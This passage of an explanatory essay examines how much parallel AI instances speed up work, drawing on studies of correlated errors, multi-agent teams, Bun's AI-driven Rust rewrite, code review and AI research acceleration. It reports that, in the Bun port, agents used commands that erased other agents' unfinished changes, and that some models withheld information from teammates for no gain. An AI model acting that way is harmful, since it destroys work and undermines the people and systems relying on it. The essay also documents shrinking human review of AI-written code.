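Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models. They divided each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its instances share, and the single answer's deviation from that average. Suppose the true number is 1,000 and a model's answers range from 50,000 to 200,000, with 100,000 in the middle. Averaging the answers removes the spread but leaves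 an estimate 100 times too high.

For the typical model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variation in errors. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ (rho) between the members of a group into the number of independent members that would be equally informative:

N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ).

With ρ = 0.906, this gives 1.1 for both N = 30 and N = 1,000. In practice, the average of 30 answers was typically only 1.7% more accurate than one answer. If the models' answers had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have cut the error by about three quarters. Making the choice of tokens more random changed the groups' errors by at most about 1%.

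The models in this experiment had at most 72 billion weights, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning. Leading models might do better, and calculations may allow a wider range of methods than estimates do. Some of the shared error could also come from the questions, although removing the 5.5% that looked mislabelled made little difference.

On olympiad problems with mixed results, Nitarach reports a negative estimated correlation between attempts in all 19 cases. But the formula behind these estimates always gives −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts, whichever of them succeed. The result is −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight. The estimates therefore provide no evidence about whether the model's mistakes are correlated.

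Fortuna and Bertalanič found that instances of a model answer any given question independently of one another. Two answers to the same question were no more likely to stray from the model's average in the same direction than in opposite directions. The coverage formula depends on this independence, so running a thousand instances can be a good way to search for a rare correct answer, even though taking a vote among them is little better than asking one.

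Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. In the same experiment, answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so even a very large group would be worth only about 1.7 independent estimates. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. Some of this agreement would probably appear among human test-takers too, since people also fall for the same tempting wrong options.

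*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The models were wrong on 9% of the questions on which all nine agreed. By the formula above, they were worth 2.2 independent judges. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, but people had disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the models' "mistakes" may be reasonable readings that they share.

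*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that another set of ten judges was equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Varying the random starting point of training didn't remove the shared errors. The mistakes of two judges that differed only in this way were more similar than those of an average pair of different models.

Tests on law questions give a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, which the paper describes as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. That seems too generous, because if 15 people guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

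### What instances share and what they don't

Shared weights make instances repeat one another's mistakes, but they also let the instances learn together. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued that this gives digital systems an advantage people can't match.

During training, a developer runs many copies of the same model on different texts. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to predict its text better. The computers average these changes and apply the average to every copy, so each copy also learns from the texts the others processed. This works because the copies have identical weights, so a given weight has the same function in all of them.

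People can't pool what they learn in this way, because no two brains have the same connections. A surgeon has to describe or demonstrate a new technique, and each colleague has to practise it. At the earlier estimate of 13 bits per second for speech, an hour's lecture carries about 47,000 bits, or less than six kilobytes. A book or a video can reach a million surgeons at once, but each of them still has to spend time learning from it.

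Installing new weights takes far less work. If a rack holds one copy of the weights and runs 3,000 instances, a million instances need about 330 racks, so the operator loads the new weights about 330 times. Every instance then has whatever skills and faults the training introduced, so a bad update can cause the same new mistake in a million places at once.

This kind of sharing normally happens only during training. Whatever an instance works out during a conversation exists only in that conversation's text and cache. If one instance spends an hour discovering that a promising method can't work, 99 others on the same problem may each spend an hour discovering it too. Brown and colleagues kept their attempts completely separate, and suggested that letting later attempts see earlier ones might help.

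A developer can save the transcripts and train the next version of the model on them. That takes time, and somebody has to decide which transcripts are worth using. The choice is fairly easy when a checker can confirm the result, as in Lean. Otherwise, it raises the same difficulty as picking one answer out of a thousand.

An operator can also copy a conversation. If an instance has spent an hour learning how a large program works, the operator can start a hundred new instances from that conversation, all with the same information. Combining a hundred conversations into one is much harder. If each contains 60,000 tokens, like the programming attempts above, an instance would have to read six million tokens to take in all of them.

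## Dividing one job among many instances

An operator can also give each instance a different part of one job. Someone has to divide the job first, and the finished parts have to fit together. The time saved depends mainly on how much of the job the instances can do at the same time.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a publisher wants to turn 950 letters into a translated book. Each letter takes an hour to translate. Deciding how to render names beforehand and editing the whole book for consistency afterwards take another 50 hours, and only one person at a time can do this work. One translator would need 1,000 hours. With a thousand translators, the letters take one hour but the rest still takes 50, so the book is ready after 51 hours, about 20 times as fast.

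Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. If f is the parallel fraction, the share of one worker's time that goes into work others could do at the same moment, then N workers finish

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

times sooner than one. With f = 95% and N = 1,000, this is 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or 19.6. No number of workers can push it past 1 / (1 − f), which here is 20.

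| Parallel fraction | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Over the 51 hours, the thousand translators are available for a combined 51,000 hours but work for only 1,000 of them. This idle time is much less of a problem for an AI system than for a firm, because a publisher would have to pay people for it, while a server can use an idle instance's share of the chips for other users' requests.

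The delay itself is the same for both. A second thousand translators would save the publisher at most half an hour, while translators who worked twice as fast would save about 25 hours. The simple product N × s, for N instances that each work s times as fast as a person, becomes

s / ((1 − f) + f/N).

A thousand instances at five times human speed would finish this book about 98 times sooner than one person, not 5,000 times.

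### Gustafson's reply

The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get a bigger computer usually take on a bigger job rather than do the same job sooner. If the publisher keeps the thousand translators for 1,000 hours and still needs 50 of those hours for names and editing, the translators can translate 950,000 letters in the remaining 950. One translator would need 950,050 hours to do the same work, so the speedup is about 950.

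Gustafson's formula for this is (1 − g) + g·N, where g is the share of the running time that the whole group spends on parallel work. In the example, g is 95%, which gives 0.05 + 950 = 950.05. Applying Amdahl's formula to the larger job gives the same answer, because 99.995% of the work in that job is translation.

The example depends on the 50 hours staying the same while the collection grows a thousandfold. This may be true of a list of names, but editing 950,000 letters into one consistent book would take far longer than editing 950. The extra letters also have to be useful to someone. Gustafson's argument works best for jobs such as searching a large archive or checking every file of a program for security faults, where there is usually more material to process and each item can be handled separately. It doesn't help much with a long proof, since a bigger proof usually has more steps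 that depend on earlier ones.

### The longest chain of steps

Amdahl's formula splits a job into only two portions, but most jobs consist of many tasks, some of which have to wait for others. Computer scientists describe such a job by its *work*, the total time all the tasks take, and its *depth*, the time taken by the longest chain of tasks in which each depends on the one before. Project managers call that chain the critical path.

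If a job has W hours of work and a depth of D hours, N workers need at least the larger of W/N and D hours. They need at most W/N + D hours if nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start. For a job with 1,000 hours of work and a depth of 30 hours, ten workers need between 100 and 130 hours, a hundred need between 30 and 40, and a thousand need between 30 and 31. Going from a hundred workers to a thousand therefore saves at most ten hours.

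Depth depends on the method, though, and another method may have a shorter chain of steps. Someone who adds up 1,024 numbers one after another does 1,023 additions in a row. A group can instead add the numbers in pairs, add the resulting 512 sums in pairs, and so on. This also takes 1,023 additions, but only ten rounds. A job that looks serial may have a parallel method that nobody has thought of yet.

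For some problems, however, nobody has found a fast parallel method. A problem parallelises well if a reasonable number of processors can solve it in very few rounds, as with addition, where doubling the list adds only one round. An ordinary computer can solve problems called *P-complete* in a reasonable time, but a fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. An example is working out the output of a large circuit of logic gates, where each gate needs the results of earlier ones. Most computer scientists think that no fast parallel method exists for these problems, but nobody has proved this.

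*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies this theory to machine learning. Its examples of inherently serial problems include physical systems, sequential decisions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change together by a fixed rule. It argues that current models can't do enough computation in sequence for these tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal propose a related hypothesis, that any model whose calculations can all run in parallel must fail on inherently serial problems.

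Cellular automata also show how hard it is to tell which problems are serial. In one simple automaton, each cell in a row is on or off, and it is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. A computer can work out the row after 1,024 steps directly from the starting row, because each cell will be on if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away is on at the start. Other rules that look just as simple have no known shortcut.

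The hypothesis has limited bearing on whether AI can solve serial problems. A language model writes one token after another, so it does more steps in sequence when it reasons for longer. The hypothesis is a reason to let one instance run longer or faster instead of adding more instances. It also concerns exact answers to the hardest cases as a problem grows, and a rough answer to an ordinary case may be much easier to compute in parallel. It doesn't establish how much of an engineer's or a lawyer's work is serial, and people also have to do inherently serial work one step at a time.

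### What coordination costs

The formulas so far assume that workers never need to talk to each other. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that newcomers have to learn how the project works, and the people who could teach them are the ones already behind schedule. Another is that the number of pairs who might have to talk grows much faster than the team. Among n workers there are

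n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, which makes 45 for ten workers, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand.

A simple model illustrates the effect. Suppose that a job has W hours of perfectly divisible work, and that each worker also has to spend c hours talking with every other worker. The team then needs

W/n + c(n − 1)

hours. With 1,000 hours of work and one hour per conversation, ten workers need 109 hours and 32 workers need about 62, which is the minimum. A hundred workers need 109 hours again. A thousand workers do the work in one hour and talk for 999, so they finish no sooner than one person would alone.

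Few organisations work this way, because most employees deal with only a few colleagues. If everyone reports to one coordinator, a thousand workers need a thousand links instead of half a million. But a coordinator who spends an hour on each report needs 1,000 hours to read them all. With a team leader for every ten workers, a manager for every ten team leaders and a director above the ten managers, the reports take about 30 hours to reach the top, ten at each level, but every level leaves out some of the detail.

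The same calculation applies to AI instances, but with different numbers. Copying a conversation to new instances avoids much of the work of bringing newcomers up to speed. Instances also communicate faster. A person speaking at 160 words per minute needs nearly five minutes to say 750 words, while an instance running at 80 tokens per second writes them in 12.5 seconds, and the instance receiving them can read them in about a second.

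In the model above, the best team size is roughly the square root of W/c. If each conversation were a hundred times shorter, taking 36 seconds instead of an hour, the best team would have about 316 members and finish in 6.3 hours, only about ten times sooner. If the work and the conversations sped up by the same factor, the best team size wouldn't change.

Instances are at a disadvantage in how much information they can hold at once. If each of 100 agents sends every other agent a 2,000-token message, each receives 198,000 tokens in the first round alone, which is too much for a model limited to 128,000 tokens. An employee of ten years has forgotten most of the messages they received but still has a good sense of how the organisation works, whereas an instance has only its training and the text it receives.

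### One agent against a small team

Researchers at Google and MIT compared teams of agents with single agents directly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used nine models from three developers: GPT-5 in three sizes, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. They tested each model alone and in four kinds of team:

- *Independent*: the agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
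- *Centralised*: a coordinating agent hands out tasks and checks the results.
- *Decentralised*: all the agents discuss the problem with one another and settle on an answer.
- *Hybrid*: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

With six sets of tasks, this would make 270 combinations, but Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available for two of the sets, so there were 260. The average success rates across the models, for a single agent and two of the four teams, were:

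| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Relative to the single agent's performance, the results range from a gain of 80.8% in finance to a loss of 70.0% in planning. Decentralised teams gained 74.5% in finance, 9.2% in web research and 5.6% in office work, but lost 41.5% in planning. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the result was a loss of 0.3%.

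Judging from the logs, finance and planning probably came out so differently because the finance work was easier to divide usefully. For a question about a merger, one agent could read the news while another went through company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. The planning tasks involved making objects in the game Minecraft, such as a stone wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the stock of materials. Both facts were available immediately, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

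These results measure the quality of the work, not the time it takes, which is the subject of Amdahl's law. Kim and colleagues gave the team and the single agent the same total budget, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, so each member of a team had much less than the single agent. This is a fair test of how best to use a fixed number of tokens, but someone who uses a thousand instances to meet a deadline would normally give each one a full budget. The budgets were also small compared with the coding runs mentioned earlier, in which each agent produced about 60,000 tokens. With more tokens per agent, the planning teams might not have fallen as far behind the single agent, although the extra agents would still have had little to do.

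Independent teams failed 63% of the time overall, compared with 53% for single agents. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. Those factors are estimates, based on tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more tasks the teams failed.

The researchers found that a single agent's success rate best predicted whether a team would help. When that rate was above roughly 45%, adding agents usually made no difference or made results worse. This rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of the cases they checked on bug-fixing and command-line tasks. Some of the averages don't fit the rule. Decentralised teams improved on a single agent's 63% success rate in office work, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single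 agent managed only 34%. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical rule and not a universal principle. This seems right, because the threshold comes from only six sets of tasks, and the tasks that suited teams worst happened to be ones that a single agent could often do.

Larger teams brought little further benefit. In tests with up to nine agents, the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The number of turns a team took grew roughly as (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. Doubling a large team therefore more than triples its turns, so each turn has to be shorter if the budget is fixed.

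### Teams of up to a hundred

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested much larger teams, from two agents to a hundred. They gave each agent a different piece of the data and asked every agent for an answer based on all of it. In the easiest of the 30 tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. Tasks of medium difficulty, such as running totals, need information mostly from neighbouring agents. In the hardest, such as sorting a list spread over all the agents, any agent may need information from any other.

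The researchers used three openly available models, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with these success rates:

| Agents | Easiest tasks | Medium tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% |
| 5 | 72% | 55% | 17% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 6% |
| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% |

Larger teams also had more data to process, since every agent received a piece of the same size. To separate the effect of team size from that of data size, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent. On the easiest tasks, GPT-OSS-120B alone succeeded 97% of the time with the data for two agents but only 20% with the data for a hundred. Teams of the same model fell from 82% to 10%. So the extra data accounts for much of the decline, but larger teams also did worse relative to a single agent with the same data.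 Teams of two succeeded 15% less often than the single agent, and teams of a hundred succeeded half as often. On the hardest tasks, teams of a hundred always failed, while one agent with all the data succeeded 10% of the time.

The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. Most of their mistakes came when they had to combine what they knew. In 37% of the runs the researchers examined, an agent answered too early. One agent in a team of a hundred answered after hearing from only 28 others and gave 208 instead of 114. In 30% of the runs, the agents didn't agree. A hundred agents calculating a checksum produced 12 different answers, though 86 of the agents gave the same one. In 29%, the agents had received all the data but miscalculated, for instance giving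 619 instead of 620.

The test is stricter than most real work because every agent has to give the complete answer. When a company asks a hundred people to count stock, it needs one correct total, and the people counting don't need to know it. An ordinary program would also do all of these calculations far more reliably. The results are most useful as a warning about teams whose members have to work out for themselves who needs to know what.

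Some of the failures come from poor cooperation rather than the limits of parallel work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models with instructions to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though they gained nothing by it. A small reward for sharing helped these models, while explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of models that had been willing to cooperate but bad at it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two agents programming together did worse than one.

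### A surgical team of agents

Brooks recommended organising programmers like a surgical team, with a few specialists supporting one person in charge. Wu, Liang and Hu tried this with AI agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026). A coordinator divides the work among agents with fixed roles, such as design and testing, and passes results between them. The agents communicate directly only when one part of the program depends on another.

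Wu and colleagues first ran ordinary teams of one to 32 agents on eight small web applications, using Moonshot's kimi-k2-turbo-preview. Teams of around eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and the researchers treat this as the most efficient size. That conclusion is doubtful because the total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, and even an agent that did nothing would lower the average per agent. The measure also leaves out the quality of the application and the time taken to build it.

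A second experiment measured both. Wu and colleagues built five web applications with an older model, moonshot-v1-8k, and compared their surgical team with two existing systems in separate sets of runs. One was MetaGPT, which also uses agents with fixed roles, and the other was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which served as the single-agent comparison:

| Comparison | Features completed | Tokens | Time |
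|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical team | 84% | 7,637 | 136 seconds |
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 seconds |
| Surgical team | 86% | 7,437 | 215 seconds |
| Claude Code | 82% | 7,280 | 160 seconds |

The surgical team did better than MetaGPT but used four times as many tokens, so its organisation may not fully explain the better results. It completed slightly more features than the single agent but took a third longer. Most of the extra time came from one application, which took the team 463 seconds and the single agent 225. The team was still about 6% slower on the other four, so dividing the job saved no time. This is unsurprising, because each application needed only seven or eight calls to the model, and the team made as many calls as the single agent.

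### Porting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to rewrite it in Rust, which rules out most of these mistakes. He estimated that this would take a small team a full year. In May 2026, he did it in 11 days with AI agents (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

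Sumner used about 50 *workflows*, which are automated loops that give tasks to many agents and collect the results. Much of the work ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions down in a guide. Other agents went through the program and recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Sumner then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

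The agents got in each other's way within about two minutes. They were all working in the same folder, and some used commands that set aside or erased unfinished changes, including those of other agents. A separate copy of the project for each agent would have filled the disk. Sumner banned the commands and put 16 agents in each of four copies. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines per minute. Two other agents were told to find what was wrong with each change, and they saw only the change, not the author's reasoning.

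Several features of the job made it possible to divide:

- The old program already settled what each file had to do and how the files fitted together, so the agents had no design to negotiate.
- Most of what an agent needed was in one old file and the shared guide. Sixty-four agents could therefore work with almost none of their 2,016 possible links in use.
- Bun's tests are written in another language, TypeScript, so they work equally well on the old and the new version. They contain about a million separate checks.

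The agents in the experiments had few of these advantages. Silo-Bench made the agents find out who needed which information, and the Minecraft tasks had no separate parts to hand out. Sumner divided the work himself before the agents started, and he changed the instructions when something went wrong. The model he used was also newer than any in those experiments, so the organisation of the work probably explains only part of the difference.

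Even here, the parallel part took a small share of the time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents translated all the files in about two days. At that point, Sumner said, "Absolutely none of it worked yet." Fixing about 1,600 compilation errors took about 12 more hours, and then the agents had to make the program's commands work and its tests pass. If the translation had taken no time, the project would still have lasted about nine days, which is only 1.2 times faster.

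Agents also worked in parallel on the later stages, but there seems to have been less work to divide. Of the 6,502 saved changes in Sumner's log, about 3,800 date from 6 May and only 55 from 10 May. Saved changes vary in size, so this is a rough measure, but it fits a project in which the last problems had to be found and fixed more or less one at a time. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting the workflows.

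Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. The year he says people would have needed is his own estimate. But the result can be partly checked. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the version of Claude Code on his computer, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

Anthropic reports that its developers moved ten other code packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines each in a month. These were migrations too, so each had a working program to copy. Developers of a new product would first have to decide what its parts should do and how they should connect, and those decisions are much harder to divide among a thousand instances.

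## Whether more output produces more results

Most work passes through several stages before anyone can use it, and the slowest stage limits how much gets finished. Suppose a newspaper's reporters write ten articles a day, and one editor, who can read twelve a day, has to read each article before it appears. If AI lets the reporters write a hundred articles a day, the paper publishes twelve. Drafts have increased tenfold and published articles by a fifth, and the backlog grows by 88 drafts a day. The editor can't pick the best twelve without reading the other 88 too.

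A tool that doubled the editor's reading speed would double what the newspaper publishes, while another tenfold rise in drafts would add nothing. The newspaper could also print articles that nobody has read first. The loss would depend on how many mistakes the editor used to catch.

### Code review at one company

Software companies have a similar arrangement. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reads the change before the developer merges it into the program.

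*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

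AI may not have caused all of that increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use in April 2026. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, with wide margins of error. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

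The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The way the company reviewed them changed as well:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
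| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests people read carefully enough to leave a written comment on rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company still merged most of the pull requests that received no written human comment.

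This doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before. In the two weeks after the company merged an AI-written change, the change's author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. But these measures don't capture faults that nobody has noticed, or code that will be hard to modify in a few years. The company was also a favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. In code repositories started before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12%, compared with 44% in newer ones.

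Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, so a few very active people may account for it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

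Reviewers also use AI to keep up. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13% to 23% let it write review comments on its own. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change, and found that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

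### From code to software that people use

More work remains between merging a change and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured these later stages using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many were already using AI privately.

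The estimates below are for developers who use autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone:

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, which is a simplification, the formula is

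Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code coming in, H is human effort, Y is the output, and the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If X and H both start at 1 and only X rises, to 2.8, the output rises to 1.24. With an unlimited amount of code, it reaches only 1.26.

Lines of code probably overstate the gain, because AI tools may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose. Releases may understate it, because one release can contain a single correction or fifty new features, and some teams publish on a fixed schedule.

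Demirer and colleagues tested more directly whether people benefit by counting new apps in four app stores, including Apple's and Google's. They used downloads or ratings to measure how much people used each app in its first three months. The number of new apps rose, but their total use didn't, and a larger share of them didn't attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps might be poor, or people might need more time to discover them, but the data don't show which.

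The additional code may still have been useful. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and improving an existing program doesn't add a new app. The rewritten version of Bun, for example, would not count as a new app, although it runs on millions of devices.

### A hundred times as many researchers

Research is also limited because a discovery is only useful the first time. Two laboratories that make the same discovery have produced one discovery between them, whereas a thousand translators working on different letters produce a thousand translations.

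The economist Charles Jones allowed for this duplication in a 1995 model of research, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. In its usual form, the rate of progress is proportional to

L^λ × A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology they have reached. For AI, A is *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much is gained by having more researchers at the same time, and duplication makes it less than one. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast. To make it a hundred times as fast, a company would need ten thousand times as many.

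The figure of 0.5 is an illustration, and the right one for AI researchers could be higher or lower. Instances of one model tend to produce similar ideas, which would increase duplication. But an operator can assign each instance a different question and record everything the instances have tried, which is hard to do with thousands of people in competing laboratories.

Speed doesn't have this disadvantage. A researcher who works a hundred times faster does a hundred years of work in a year and knows at every point what they have already tried. Commenters on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish "serial" from "parallel" acceleration of labour. In Jones's model, N researchers who each work s times as fast as a person make progress s × N^λ times as fast as one person. If λ is 0.5, a hundred instances at five times human speed would make progress 50 times as fast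 as one person, rather than 500 times as fast.

The other exponent, β (beta), measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI developers' research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. In the model, this implies that λ and β are about equal, so if λ is 0.5, β is also about 0.5.

Suppose a company suddenly gets a hundred times as many researchers, and their number then stays fixed. Progress is ten times as fast at first but slows as the easier improvements run out. Once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, progress is back to its original pace. By this calculation, the company makes about 3.4 years' worth of progress at the old rate in the first year, and only 1.1 years' worth in the second.

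### Waiting for experiments

The model so far assumes that researchers can test their ideas, which in AI takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

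If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments adds 99,000 AI researchers, the number of chips per researcher falls from 100 to one, and the AI researchers also need chips to run on. They might compensate by planning experiments more carefully or stopping bad ones early, but nobody knows how much this would help. Whitfill and Wu, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

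Small experiments are cheaper, but they may not answer the important questions. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Some improvements may therefore be hard to detect, or bring little benefit, until a developer can afford a large training run.

Experiments outside a computer have a more obvious limit. Suppose that developing a drug takes a year of design, a two-year trial and six months of analysis. If AI reduced the design and analysis to almost nothing, the project would still take at least two years, down from three and a half. A company with many AI researchers could test a hundred drugs at once if it had enough patients and laboratories. But if each trial depends on the result of the one before, five trials would still take ten years. Anthropic makes the same point about effects that appear only after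 decades of use, which no researcher, however intelligent, can observe sooner.

### How much faster AI research has become

AI companies are the best place to look for a speed-up, because their staff use the newest models and much of their work is programming. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

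This index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, considers its research significantly faster because of AI but doesn't yet believe it is moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

That is much less than other figures from Anthropic might suggest. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

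But the figures needn't contradict each other. If more than a third of a project's original length was spent on things other than staff work, such as waiting for experiments, the project would move less than twice as fast even if staff really worked four times as fast. The company's caution about the overall pace and the large gains on individual tasks both fit the pattern in the two studies of developers.

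Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the speed-up could sustain itself, since better models help researchers find better algorithms, which in turn produce better models. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to that score.

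For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to increase research effort by about 1%, which would lead to another 1% rise in efficiency. Each full point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must therefore increase research effort by about 15% (1% / 0.065).

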